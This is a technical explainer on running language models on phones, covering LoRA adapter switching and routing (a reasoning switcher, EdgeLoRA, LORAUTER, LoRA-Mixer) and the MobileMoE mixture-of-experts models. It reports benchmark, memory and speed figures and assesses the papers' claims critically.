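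Samsung later used a 3-billion-parameter model with adapters on the Galaxy S25 for eight functions, including correcting text, changing its style and summarising it. The function the user opens determines which adapter the model uses. Peak memory was about 2.5 GB. Kodavanti and colleagues compared the compressed model with the uncompressed one on four of the functions in nine languages. The compressed model kept at least 95% of the uncompressed model's score in 34 of the 36 cases, but only 83% for summaries in Chinese.

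### What a frozen base protects

Removing an adapter restores the base model exactly, but only if the device stores the two separately. Licardo and Tanković, for example, merged their shopping adapter into the model. Rounding the merged weights to 4 bits makes it impossible to recover the original weights by subtracting the adapter.

While the adapter is on, the model can lose abilities even in subjects the adapter was trained on. In *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge*, Bondarenko, Hehn and colleagues (2026) at the chip company Qualcomm trained adapters that make a model write out its reasoning before it answers. They used 1.2 million examples of reasoning about mathematics, programming and science, written by a larger model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Qwen 2.5 7B.

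| Test | Adapter off | Adapter on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 76 | 93 |
| LiveCodeBench (harder programming) | 36 | 54 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 83 | 60 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 80 | 57 |

The adapter improved the model at hard programming problems and made it worse at easy ones. Bondarenko and colleagues attribute the decline to answer format, because the easier tests, HumanEval and MBPP, call for a short program straight away, while the adapter had been trained to reason first. They checked that the testing software had not cut the answers off. Full fine-tuning on the same data gave scores of 58 and 56 on those tests, so in this experiment the adapter preserved the model's old abilities only slightly better than full fine-tuning did.

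If a device can switch the adapter on and off, the loss depends on how often the adapter is on at the wrong time. Suppose the device wrongly turns on the reasoning adapter for 10% of short programming requests like those in HumanEval. Its expected score is then 0.9 × 83 + 0.1 × 60 = 80.7, a loss of 2.3 points instead of 23. This assumes the mistakes are no more common on requests where the adapter does the most harm.

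### A switch for reasoning

Bondarenko and colleagues built a classifier, the switcher, to decide when to turn the adapter on. It protects easy answers and saves time. On one arithmetic problem, the reasoning model found the answer early but kept checking it and wrote 3,118 tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits can generate at most 17 tokens a second if memory delivers 60 GB per second, so the answer would take at least three minutes.

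The switcher runs while the base model reads the prompt. It takes the numbers from the model's last layer, averages them over the prompt and passes them through a network with one hidden layer of 8 units. The base model uses the reasoning adapter to answer only if the resulting score is above a threshold.

Phones usually process long prompts in pieces, so the switcher updates its average after every 128 tokens:

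new average = ½ × average of the latest piece + ½ × previous average.

The phone doesn't have to store the numbers for the whole prompt, but the latest piece always counts for half. In a prompt of five pieces, the first counts for a sixteenth. A question followed by a long document might therefore have too little influence on the decision, although the model's attention carries some information about the question into later pieces.

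The switcher was trained on about 2,000 questions. The easy ones came from a reading-comprehension test and the mathematics part of MMLU, and the hard ones from a set of difficult problems and from StrategyQA, which requires several steps of everyday reasoning. Each question's label depended on its dataset, not on whether the adapter had improved the answer. The switcher therefore learned to recognise questions that look difficult, which may not be the ones where reasoning helps this model.

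On MATH500, lowering the threshold sent more questions to the adapter, and accuracy rose smoothly from the base model's level to the reasoning model's. Answers also became longer, so a developer can set the threshold to balance accuracy against response time. But Bondarenko and colleagues designed the switcher mainly for everyday requests, which they expect to be mostly simple. MATH500 contains only mathematics, so the test doesn't show how often ordinary conversation would trigger the adapter, or whether the switcher would prevent the losses on short programs.

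They also shortened the reasoning. In a further stage of reinforcement learning, a correct answer earned less reward the further it exceeded a length limit given in the prompt. Answers became 2.4 times shorter on average. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, after which the model had to answer at once, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 34% to 62%. With up to 32,000 tokens available, accuracy fell from 95% to 92%, but the shorter reasoning is still the better choice on a phone.

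The adapter worked less well on a smaller base model. It raised Qwen 2.5 3B from 66% to 79% on MATH500, while full fine-tuning on the same examples reached 92%. At 8 bits per weight, the 3B adapter takes about 0.24 GB, compared with 1.5 GB for a second, fully fine-tuned model at 4 bits. A developer with enough flash storage might reasonably prefer the second model if mathematics matters enough.

An adapter also has to match the compressed base model it will run on. When Bondarenko and colleagues trained an adapter on the 16-bit model and attached it to a crudely rounded 4-bit version, the combination scored zero on all five reasoning tests. The crude rounding had badly damaged the base model. With better rounding and an adapter trained on the rounded model, the average score was 58.1%, compared with 60.5% at 16 bits. A developer who updates the base model or changes its rounding may therefore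 have to retrain every adapter.

### Sharing the KV cache

By the time the switcher selects an adapter, the base model has already processed the prompt and filled the KV cache. An ordinary LoRA adapter cannot use that cache because it changes the matrices that compute the keys and values stored there. The phone would have to process the whole prompt again with the adapter on, which would delay the first word of the answer.

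Bondarenko and colleagues avoid this by switching the adapter off for the prompt during training too. For a token whose internal numbers are h, the model stores the key

W · h if the token is in the prompt, and (W + BA) · h if it is in the answer,

and it computes the values in the same way. The adapter thus learns to write answers using a cache that the base model produced, and training this way did not reduce reasoning accuracy.

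*Activated LoRA* (2025) had already described adapters that work with the base model's cache. These adapters can all share one prompt cache, which saves memory as well as time. With Qwen 2.5 1.5B, ten ordinary adapters working on the same 2,048 tokens would need 590 MB of caches in total, instead of 59 MB for one shared cache.

Neither the base model nor another adapter can reuse the cache for text that an adapter generated. If the reasoning adapter generates 3,000 tokens and the base model handles the next message, the phone must first process any part of that answer that stays in the conversation. But the cache for the prompt can be reused in both directions, as *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) explains. If an adapter processes a document first, the base model can use the resulting cache.

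An adapter that changes during a conversation causes a similar problem, since its old cache entries no longer match the new weights. *LiveLoRA* (2026) keeps the matrix A fixed and changes only B, so the software can update the old entries exactly, without rerunning the model on the whole conversation.

### EdgeLoRA: many users and many adapters

A single device, such as a small computer that runs the assistants in an office, sometimes serves several people at once. *EdgeLoRA* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for this built on llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary hardware. They report that llama.cpp loads every adapter into memory at startup and can process requests together only if they use the same adapter.

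EdgeLoRA keeps recently used adapters in memory and leaves the rest in permanent storage. When it needs space, it removes the adapter that has gone unused the longest from memory. It reserves blocks of equal size in advance, so loading an adapter only requires filling a free block.

It also processes requests for different adapters together. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, the outputs of one matrix are

W · [x₁, …, xₙ] + [B₁A₁x₁, …, BₙAₙxₙ].

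The first term uses the same large matrix W for every request, so the device reads W once for the whole batch. Only the small matrices differ, and EdgeLoRA groups requests that share them.

EdgeLoRA lets users name the adapter they want. If they don't, a router scores each adapter between 0 and 1 for the prompt. EdgeLoRA then uses the best of the three highest-scoring adapters that is already in memory, and loads one from storage only if none of the three is there. This saves loading time but may produce a worse answer than the top-scoring adapter would.

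Shen and colleagues tested the system on a Raspberry Pi 5 and on two Nvidia Jetson computers, which have graphics processors. The table gives completed requests per second.

| Device and model | Adapters | llama.cpp | EdgeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson AGX Orin, Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| | 1,000 | out of memory | 0.42 |
| Jetson Orin Nano, Llama 3.2 3B | 20 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| | 500 | out of memory | 0.25 |
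| Raspberry Pi 5, OpenELM 1.1B | 20 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| | 200 | out of memory | 0.18 |

With 20 adapters, EdgeLoRA was 2.2 to 4.1 times as fast as llama.cpp. Its maximum speed may be higher than the tests showed, because it handled nearly all the requests it received, and these arrived at average rates of only 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 per second on the three devices. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it also used 28 watts, compared with 32 for llama.cpp.

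The figure of 1,000 adapters is less impressive than it sounds because most of them stayed in storage throughout each test. By default, a test lasted five minutes, which at 0.5 requests per second means about 150 requests. The result shows that a large collection does little harm if people use only a small part of it, which Shen and colleagues consider typical.

A single phone user would gain much less speed. With Llama 3.2 3B on the Orin Nano, EdgeLoRA completed 0.43 requests per second when it could handle twenty at once, but 0.07 when it handled one at a time. Its lead over llama.cpp also shrank when requests came in bursts with long gaps between them, and in the most uneven test both completed 0.03 requests per second. The memory saving would still help a single user, who could keep many adapters in flash.

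EdgeLoRA takes about as long to choose an adapter automatically as it does to read the prompt, because its router is the base model with its own LoRA adapter and an extra output layer. The device therefore reads the prompt once to choose and again to answer. With OpenELM 1.1B on the Orin Nano and 20 adapters, the first token arrived after 0.51 seconds on average, compared with 0.29 seconds when users chose the adapter themselves. Bondarenko and colleagues' switcher avoids the second reading, but it chooses only between one adapter and none.

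The speed tests used simulated rankings of the adapters, so they did not measure whether EdgeLoRA chose well. In a separate test, the router chose between six published versions of Llama 3.1 8B on five benchmarks. It averaged 38.2%, compared with 35.9% for the original model and 37.1% for the best single version. The router beat all the individual versions on only two of the five benchmarks, although Shen and colleagues describe it as consistently better than them. Its training and test questions came from the same benchmarks, so requests from real users would probably be harder to route.

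## Choosing among many adapters: LORAUTER

EdgeLoRA's router chose among six versions of one model. Developers have uploaded more than 2,300 adapters for Llama 2 7B alone to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Requests arrive without a label identifying the right adapter, and some may belong to tasks for which nobody has trained one. A wrong choice can greatly reduce accuracy. Shen and colleagues compared a mathematics specialist with a general assistant, both fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B. The specialist scored 91.7% on school mathematics and the assistant 84.5%, but on the general-knowledge test MMLU the specialist scored 36.9% and the assistant 68.2%.

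*Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026) presents LORAUTER, a router for LoRA adapters. It estimates which known tasks a request resembles, then combines the adapters that do best on those tasks.

### From a request to a mixture of adapters

The developer starts with a list of tasks, such as translation or judging film reviews, and up to 200 labelled examples of each. A method called successive halving then picks an adapter for each task. All the adapters answer a few examples, the worst ones drop out, and the rest answer more, until one is left. The adapters picked this way were very close to the best possible choice, and finding them took less than half as many tests as giving every adapter the same number of examples. The developer doesn't need to know what data the adapters were trained on.

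Next, a text encoder turns examples of each task into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for similar texts. The embedding of task i is the average over m of its examples,

eᵢ = (1/m) Σⱼ E(I ⊕ vⱼ),

where vⱼ is an example, E is the encoder and I is a fixed instruction, "Represent the sentence for similar task retrieval", placed in front of it. The developer can do all of this before the app reaches any user.

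When a request q arrives, the encoder computes its embedding in the same way, and the router compares it with each task by cosine similarity,

sᵢ = (e_q · eᵢ) / (‖e_q‖ ‖eᵢ‖),

which is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The router keeps the most similar tasks, normally three, and uses a softmax to turn their similarities into weights that add up to 1:

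wᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ), with τ = 0.2.

For a token whose internal numbers are h, each adapted layer then computes

W · h + Σᵢ wᵢ BᵢAᵢ · h.

Suppose someone asks whether "The shop shut at six" contradicts "The shop was open at seven". With invented similarities, the calculation is as follows.

| Most similar tasks | Similarity | exp(s/0.2) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging how two sentences relate | 0.80 | 54.6 | 0.63 |
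| Reading comprehension | 0.60 | 20.1 | 0.23 |
| Spotting paraphrases | 0.50 | 12.2 | 0.14 |

If the three adapters, each used alone, would change one of the layer's output numbers by +1.0, +0.4 and −0.5, the mixture changes it by 0.63 × 1.0 + 0.23 × 0.4 − 0.14 × 0.5 = 0.65.

The weights depend only on the differences between the similarities. Similarities of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10 would give the same weights, although such a request hardly resembles any of the tasks, so LORAUTER never uses the base model without adapters.

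### Adding outputs or adding matrices

LORAUTER combines adapters in output space, which means that it adds up what they produce. LoraHub, an earlier method, combines them in weight space by adding their matrices first:

W · h + (Σᵢ wᵢBᵢ)(Σᵢ wᵢAᵢ) · h.

With two adapters, the product of the brackets is

w₁²B₁A₁ + w₂²B₂A₂ + w₁w₂(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁).

With weights of 0.5, each adapter has a quarter of its normal effect instead of half. The rest of the combined update comes from the cross-terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which multiply matrices that were never trained together. *LoRASpace* (Sathiyalogeswaran, De Silva and colleagues, 2026) attributes the poorer results of this kind of fusion to errors from these cross-terms.

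Combining adapters in weight space need not cause this problem. D Souza, Jackson and colleagues (2026) point out in *LoRAWeaver* that adding the adapters' outputs is mathematically the same as adding their products BᵢAᵢ. The problem arises only when B and A are averaged separately. LORAUTER also keeps its weights fixed for the whole request, so a device could stack the matrices of its three adapters and run them as a single adapter with three times the rank.

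### Results on 48 tasks

Dhasade and colleagues tested LORAUTER on 48 tasks from FLAN, a collection of language datasets rewritten as instructions. They used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, one adapter of rank 6 for each task, and 50 test questions per task. The table gives each score as a percentage of the score achieved by the task's own adapter. For the "unseen" columns, they removed the task's adapter and examples before routing.

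| Method | 7B, seen | 7B, unseen | 13B, seen | 13B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LORAUTER | 101.2 | 88.4 | 98.8 | 86.8 |
| LoraRetriever | 92.9 | 83.2 | 95.6 | 85.9 |
| Arrow | 82.5 | 82.0 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| LoraHub | 68.6 | 67.8 | 68.2 | 66.1 |

On unseen tasks, LORAUTER's lead over LoraRetriever is 5.2 points with the smaller model but only 0.9 with the larger one. Replacing LORAUTER's weights for the three adapters with equal ones, as LoraRetriever uses, lowered the 7B score from 101.2% to 96.7% on seen tasks but raised it from 88.4% to 89.9% on unseen ones.

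LoraHub may have scored low partly because the set-up let it combine only 20 randomly picked adapters. When D Souza and colleagues ran it on the same benchmark, it got 89.5% of sentiment questions right with the 7B model, compared with 61.0% in Dhasade and colleagues' test.

If a developer has examples of a new task but no adapter for it, the tournament can pick the best existing adapter. With adapters chosen this way, LORAUTER's score with the 7B model rose from 88.4% to 92.7%.

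The researchers also replaced the 48 adapters with 1,567 from Hugging Face, knowing nothing about how these had been trained. LORAUTER scored 85.7% without examples of the task and 89.6% with them, about 3 points less than with the original adapters. Some of the downloaded adapters may have been trained on the test tasks, which would have made the test easier. But the result is useful for small devices because the tournament leaves at most one adapter per task, so a phone would have to store no more than 48 of the 1,567.

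### How a mixture can beat the task's own adapter

Dhasade and colleagues call the task's own adapter the "oracle", but it is not always the best one for the task. On ARC-Easy, a school science test, the 7B model got 48% right with its own adapter, 78% with LORAUTER's mixture and 82% with a mixture that excluded its own adapter. Something presumably went wrong in that adapter's training. If the task each question belongs to is known, using only the adapter that did best on that task's examples gives an average of 104.4% of the oracle's score, which is better than LORAUTER's result and involves no mixing. With the 13B model, the same method gives only 100.3%.

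Mixing adapters seems to help a little. The 7B model scored 101.2% with three adapters and 99.0% with only the most similar task's adapter. Adapters for related tasks may have learned the same useful behaviour, such as choosing one of the listed answers, while their mistakes partly cancel out. Mixing also reduces the harm when the encoder ranks the wrong task first.

The 101.2% average does not reliably show that LORAUTER is better than the tasks' own adapters. LORAUTER was ahead in only four of the ten task groups that make up the average. Its largest lead, 63% to 51%, was in working out what a pronoun refers to, a group with only 100 test questions. Without that group, the average would be 98.7%. In a separate comparison, mixing four adapters instead of three lowered the average from 101.6% to 99.9%. LORAUTER roughly matches the tasks' own adapters, which is still a good result for a system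 that has to infer the task.

### How unfamiliar the unseen tasks are

Removing one task leaves 47 others from the same collection, some of them closely related to it. The table shows correct answers for the 7B model.

| Task | Own adapter | LORAUTER without it |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched (how two sentences relate) | 88% | 86% |
| SQuAD 1 (finding an answer in a passage) | 68% | 64% |
| SQuAD 2 (the same, but some questions have no answer) | 62% | 14% |
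| ReCoRD (filling a gap in a news text) | 70% | 30% |

MNLI has two versions, each with its own adapter, so removing one adapter has little effect. SQuAD 2 is similar to SQuAD 1, but SQuAD 1 has no unanswerable questions, so an adapter trained on it does not learn to recognise them. The 88.4% average therefore includes some tasks that LORAUTER handles almost as well as before and others on which it mostly fails.

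The encoder had an advantage too. LORAUTER uses LoraRetriever's encoder. According to *Task-Aware LoRA Adapter Composition via Similarity Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026), LoraRetriever's developers trained it to tell whether two examples come from the same task. They used only a subset of the tasks, but some of those may be among LORAUTER's "unseen" ones. Dhasade and colleagues call their method training-free, which is true only if the encoder is excluded.

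D Souza and colleagues set a harder test for their own router, LoRAWeaver. They used the same 48 adapters on tests from outside the collection and compared the results with the base model without any adapter. With the 7B model, LoRAWeaver raised the MMLU score from 30.2% to 47.9%, but it raised the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles, only from 39.3% to 40.5%. LoraRetriever lowered the puzzle score to 36.3%, which is worse than using no adapter.

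On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the base model scored zero and LoRAWeaver scored 3.9%. The zero suggests that the base model did not give its answers in the form the grading program required. The original Llama 2 models had not been trained to follow instructions, and almost any of the 48 adapters would train them to give a short, direct answer. An assistant on a phone already does this, so it would probably gain less from adapters made for other tasks.

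### What the rival methods need

| Method | What the developer needs | What the software does for a request |
|---|---|---|
| LoraHub | Labelled examples of the new task | Applies one fixed mixture for that task |
| LoraRetriever | Examples from each adapter's training data | Compares the request with every adapter |
| Arrow | Only the adapters' weights | Scores every adapter in every layer |
| LORAUTER | Labelled examples of each task on the list | Compares the request with every task |
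| LoRA-Mixer | Data for training the router | Scores the adapters for each token |

Arrow finds the direction in which each adapter's product BA amplifies its input most, and gives higher scores to adapters whose direction matches the token being processed. It needs no examples, but scoring every adapter in every layer for each token takes time. LoRAWeaver also scores every adapter in every layer, but only once per request, which took about 0.29 seconds for 48 adapters on a data-centre chip.

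Dhasade and colleagues stress that the computation LORAUTER needs to select adapters grows with the number of tasks instead of the number of adapters, but this saves little in practice. Comparing a request with 1,567 embeddings of, say, 768 numbers takes 1.2 million multiplications, while a 1-billion-parameter model needs about a billion to generate one token. Running the encoder also takes far longer than the comparisons. LORAUTER's greater advantage over LoraRetriever is that it can use adapters whose training data is secret or lost.

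Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Mixer*, train a router that gives each token its own mixture of adapters, much as a mixture of experts does. To train it, they add

α Σᵢ p̄ᵢf̄ᵢ − λ · H(p)

to the ordinary loss. Here, p̄ᵢ is the average probability the router gives adapter i, f̄ᵢ is how much the adapter is actually used, and H(p) is the entropy, which is high when the router spreads its probability evenly over the adapters for a token. The first term discourages the router from overusing a few adapters. Li and colleagues want the second to make the choice for each token more decisive, but the minus sign does the opposite. Training lowers the loss, so the printed formula rewards high entropy.

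They report gains of 3.79% on GSM8K and 3.95% on ARC-Challenge over earlier methods, with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Their router learns from data that covers the adapters' subjects, so a developer who adds an adapter normally has to retrain the router. With LORAUTER, the developer only reruns the tournaments.

### Memory on the device

At 4 bits per weight, Llama 2 7B takes 3.5 GB, which fits only a generous phone memory budget, and the 13B model takes 6.5 GB, which exceeds even that. The 48 adapters add only 0.3 GB, at 6.3 MB each in 16-bit precision. Compressing them together would help little. Sathiyalogeswaran and colleagues found that a shared set of directions for these 48 would have to be 96% as large as the adapters' combined ranks.

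The text encoder could take up more memory than all the adapters. LoraRetriever's encoder belongs to the INSTRUCTOR family, whose largest version has about 1.5 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, a model of that size would take 0.75 GB, as much as a compact language model. LORAUTER may also choose a new mixture of adapters for each message in a conversation, in which case the phone could not reuse the KV cache from earlier messages.

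The base model can replace the encoder. Ji, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Parametric Memory Decoding for Zero-Shot Routing in LoRA-Based External Parametric Memory*, let the base model read the request once, take its internal numbers u, and score each adapter in each layer by

‖BAu‖² / (‖u‖² ‖BA‖²).

This measures how strongly the adapter responds to the request, corrected for the adapter's overall size. With Qwen 3 4B, the method picked the right adapter for 89.7% of requests that called for a particular skill, compared with 88.4% for an ordinary text encoder and 13.9% for Arrow. When each adapter held the contents of a set of documents, the method was right 61.3% of the time, compared with 82.0% for BM25, a simple keyword-matching formula.

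### Routing on models with 1 and 3 billion parameters

Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Select, Not Relearn*, tested routers on models small enough for a phone. They used Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and trained five adapters for each, one per task: school mathematics, science questions, medical exams, reading comprehension and grammar. Their own router picks one adapter for each token and applies it at full strength, because each adapter learned its task that way. They also trained a simpler router, in which BERT, an older and much smaller language model, reads the prompt and picks one adapter for the whole prompt. The table gives average accuracy on the five tasks.

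| Method | 1B | 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Task's own adapter | 49.2% | 72.7% |
| BERT, one adapter per prompt | – | 72.8% |
| Molavi and colleagues' router, one adapter per token | 47.0% | 72.1% |
| LoRA-Mixer, two adapters per token | 43.9% | 70.8% |
| LoraHub | – | 67.8% |

BERT picked the right adapter 99.7% of the time, and the 3B model did as well with BERT choosing as it did when the correct adapter was selected by hand. This version of BERT has about 110 million parameters, which take up 220 MB at 16 bits. The phone needs only the chosen adapter in DRAM, whereas switching adapters at every token requires all five. In the 3B test, LoRA-Mixer, which also retrains the adapters, had about 606 million trainable parameters, probably most of them in the adapters. Those parameters would take up 1.2 GB at 16 bits, almost as much as the base model at 4 bits.

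Using one adapter per prompt works less well when a prompt contains two tasks. Molavi and colleagues put a mathematics problem and a reading question into the same prompt. When BERT chose one adapter for the whole prompt, the 3B model answered 61.6% of the mathematics problems and 63.9% of the reading questions correctly. With one adapter per token, it answered 59.0% and 73.0% correctly. None of the routers had been trained on mixed prompts.

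The five subjects are easy to tell apart, and requests in nearly every real app would be harder to classify. The original 3B model scored 1.8% on school mathematics, compared with 75.4% with the right adapter. The test required answers in JSON, so much of that improvement may again come from learning the format. The experiment still supports using a small classifier rather than LORAUTER's mixtures on a phone with a handful of very different adapters, at least when every request fits one of those adapters.

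For other requests, Molavi and colleagues suggest adding a route that bypasses all the adapters. *Towards Continual Motion-Language Agents* (2026) describes one way to do this, for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model that works with descriptions of human movement. Each adapter has a small network trained to compress and reconstruct the embeddings of inputs from that adapter's task. The model uses the adapter whose network has the smallest error. If every network's error is above its threshold, the router marks the input as unseen. An app could then let the base model answer alone.

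## A mixture of experts that fits in a phone's memory: MobileMoE

Most of the adapter routers described so far choose once per request, from adapters that developers trained separately. In a mixture of experts, a router in each layer chooses experts for every token, and the routers and experts are trained together during pre-training. MobileMoE is a family of three such models for phones. Chen and colleagues at Meta released it in May 2026 and are presenting it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2026.

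| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileMoE-S | 0.27 billion | 1.26 billion | 20 |
| MobileMoE-M | 0.53 billion | 2.82 billion | 26 |
| MobileMoE-L | 0.92 billion | 5.33 billion | 32 |

### Inside one layer

In each layer, 60 small experts and one larger, shared expert take the place of the usual feed-forward block. For a token whose internal numbers are x, the router gives each of the 60 small experts a score,

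sᵢ = σ(wᵢ · x),

where wᵢ is a row of trained weights for expert i and σ squeezes the result into the range between 0 and 1. The router keeps the four experts with the highest scores and divides each of those scores by their sum to get the weights gᵢ. The layer then computes

E_shared(x) + Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x),

with the sum taken over the four chosen experts. If their scores are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 2.0, the weights are 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The other 56 small experts do nothing for this token.

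Chen and colleagues arrived at these numbers in steps, starting with eight full-size experts, of which each token used one. They then split every expert into eight smaller ones and let each token use eight of the resulting 64. This leaves the active and total parameters unchanged, but the router can choose among 4.4 billion combinations of experts per layer instead of eight. Splitting lowered the loss, but going from eight pieces to sixteen made training about 50% slower and brought almost no further improvement.

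Finally, MobileMoE replaced four of the eight active experts with one shared expert, four times the size of the others, which processes every token. The shared expert is meant to learn what all text has in common so the small experts can specialise. This change lowered the loss again.

Researchers disagree about whether a shared expert helps. In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) describe an open mixture of experts with 1.3 billion active and 6.9 billion total parameters. When they made one of four active experts shared, the model did slightly worse, which they attribute to the smaller number of possible combinations of experts. But their shared expert was the same size as the others, whereas MobileMoE's does half of the expert computation for each token, so the two experiments tested rather different designs.

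A router also has to learn to use all its experts. Without any correction, it tends to send most tokens to a few favourites, which then get most of the training. In a trial by Muennighoff and colleagues, the first layer's router initially sent every token to the same expert. It later began using a second one, but most of the others stayed idle while still taking up memory. The usual remedy is to add a small multiple of

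N · Σ fᵢPᵢ

to the training loss, where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. If each token uses one of eight experts, this term is 1 when the load is perfectly even and 8 when one expert gets everything. MobileMoE uses a different remedy, in which the training program adjusts a bias on each expert's score according to how heavily the router has been using that expert.

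### Every expert needs storage

Chen and colleagues estimate the memory a model needs as

(b/8) · N_total + (c/8) · 2 · T · n · k · d.

The first part is for the weights, at b bits each. The second is for the KV cache, at c bits per number. T is the length of the text in tokens, n the number of layers, k the number of key-value heads (separate sets of keys and values) per layer, and d the size of each head. The 2 is there because the cache stores both keys and values. All three models have four key-value heads per layer, each of size 64.

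At 8 bits per value and 8,192 tokens, the smallest model's cache takes 2 × 8,192 × 20 × 4 × 64 bytes, or 84 MB. The largest model has 32 layers instead of 20, so its cache takes 134 MB.

| Memory | MobileMoE-S | MobileMoE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, by the formula | 0.63 GB | 2.67 GB |
| Weights, as reported | 0.68 GB | 2.75 GB |
| Reported weights plus cache | 0.76 GB | 2.88 GB |
| Peak on a Galaxy S25, 8,192-token prompt | 1.49 GB | 4.71 GB |

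The measured peak is much higher because it includes working buffers and other overhead. The largest model stays just under the 5 GB that the designers allow for an app, but far above the 2 GB that more cautious developers count on. The middle model used 1.98 GB with the shortest prompts and 2.77 GB with the longest.

Most of this memory holds experts that a given token doesn't use. In MobileMoE-S, each small expert has three matrices of 768 × 384, or 0.88 million weights. The 20 layers have 1.13 billion expert weights, counting the shared expert as four small ones, and these make up 90% of the model. Each token uses an eighth of them, 0.14 billion, along with 0.13 billion weights for attention and the vocabulary.

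The software loads an expert into DRAM only when a token is first routed to it, but this saves little memory in normal use. The largest model's memory use peaked at 1.72 GB with a 256-token prompt that repeated the same token, but at 3.66 GB with real prompts of the same length about code, mathematics and general knowledge, because varied text activates many more experts.

### How many experts suit a phone

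Extra experts take up memory that could go towards a larger active model. To find the best compromise, Chen and colleagues trained models with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 full-size experts, at three active sizes, on 100 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from a model's design and the amount of training:

loss = A · Eᵟ · N^(α + γ ln E) + B · E^ω · D^(β + ζ ln E) + c.

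N is the number of active parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E a slightly adjusted count of the experts. The first term is the loss from having too few active parameters, the second is the loss from too little training text, and c is the loss that remains however large N and D become. Because E appears in both terms and in their exponents, the benefit of extra experts can vary with the model's size and how long it trains. With its nine constants fitted, the formula reproduced more than 100 measured losses with a typical error of 0.008.

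The researchers then looked for the design with the lowest predicted loss at each memory budget. Above 0.25 GB, a mixture of experts always beat a dense model. Four to eight experts were best for most phone budgets, and eight were best at 5 GB. Using more than eight helped little, and in one set of runs the model with 32 experts did worse than the one with eight. These counts refer to full-size experts, before splitting. Eight of them correspond to the 60 small experts and one shared expert in the finished models.

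The law comes from runs of at most 500 billion tokens, whereas the released models were trained on about 6 trillion. The best number of experts could differ with twelve times as much training.

### Accuracy for computation and for memory

Chen and colleagues compared the finished models with others on 14 tests of common sense, factual knowledge, science, reading and reasoning, and on eight harder tests that include programming and instruction following. The table gives average scores at 16 bits and the memory the weights would need at 4 bits. Jet-Nemotron 4B is a dense model designed for speed.

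| Model | Active parameters | Weights at 4 bits | 14 tests | 8 harder tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileMoE-S | 0.27 billion | 0.63 GB | 46.7 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B (dense) | 1.2 billion | 0.6 GB | 46.9 | 30.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B (dense) | 1.9 billion | 0.95 GB | 50.8 | 42.7 |
| MobileMoE-M | 0.53 billion | 1.41 GB | 55.3 | 38.4 |
| Jet-Nemotron 4B (dense) | 4.0 billion | 2.0 GB | 56.3 | 44.5 |
| MobileMoE-L | 0.92 billion | 2.67 GB | 60.1 | 44.4 |
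| OLMoE | 1.3 billion | 3.45 GB | 55.6 | 26.4 |

The MobileMoE models perform very well for the computation they need. The smallest, MobileMoE-S, roughly matches Llama 3.2 1B with less than a quarter of the active parameters. The advantage is much less clear for the memory they need. MobileMoE-S's weights take up about as much space as Llama's. On the harder tests, MobileMoE-L is level with Jet-Nemotron 4B, which needs a quarter less memory, and only 1.7 points ahead of Qwen 3.5 2B, which needs about a third as much.

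This does not refute the scaling law, which compares models trained on the same data. The benchmark comparison covers models that differ in both design and training, and only one of the dense models has more than 2 billion parameters.

Training also explains much of MobileMoE-L's lead over OLMoE. MobileMoE-L is 4.5 points ahead on the 14 tests, but only about 1 point ahead without the GSM8K mathematics problems and DROP, a reading test that often requires counting or arithmetic. Muennighoff and colleagues say that OLMoE's pre-training included relatively little mathematics. They have since released a newer version, which the comparison leaves out. Even so, MobileMoE-L achieves its lead with 23% fewer total parameters.

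Quantising the MobileMoE models to 4 bits lowered their average scores by 2.3 to 2.8 points. The middle model's score on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, fell much further, from 17.5 to 5.0. Its score on TriviaQA, a similar test, fell by only 4.5 points, so quantisation may have harmed its ability to answer in the expected format more than its knowledge of facts.

### Speed on two phones

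The speed tests compare the 4-bit models with MobileLLM-Pro, Meta's dense phone model with 1.1 billion parameters. The phone processes the prompt during prefill and generates the answer during decoding. The table gives the results for prompts of 1,024 tokens on the phones' ordinary processors.

| Model | Galaxy S25, prefill | Galaxy S25, decoding | iPhone 16 Pro, prefill | iPhone 16 Pro, decoding |
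|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileLLM-Pro | 4.3 s | 46 tokens/s | 6.0 s | 49 tokens/s |
| MobileMoE-S | 2.0 s | 112 tokens/s | 2.1 s | 148 tokens/s |
| MobileMoE-M | 4.3 s | 65 tokens/s | 4.7 s | 76 tokens/s |
| MobileMoE-L | 9.0 s | 37 tokens/s | 8.6 s | 43 tokens/s |

Across the prompt lengths and processors tested, MobileMoE-S was 1.8 to 3.8 times as fast as MobileLLM-Pro at prefill and 2.2 to 3.4 times as fast at decoding. The 3.8-fold speedup was on the iPhone's GPU. On CPUs, prefill was 1.8 to 3.1 times as fast.

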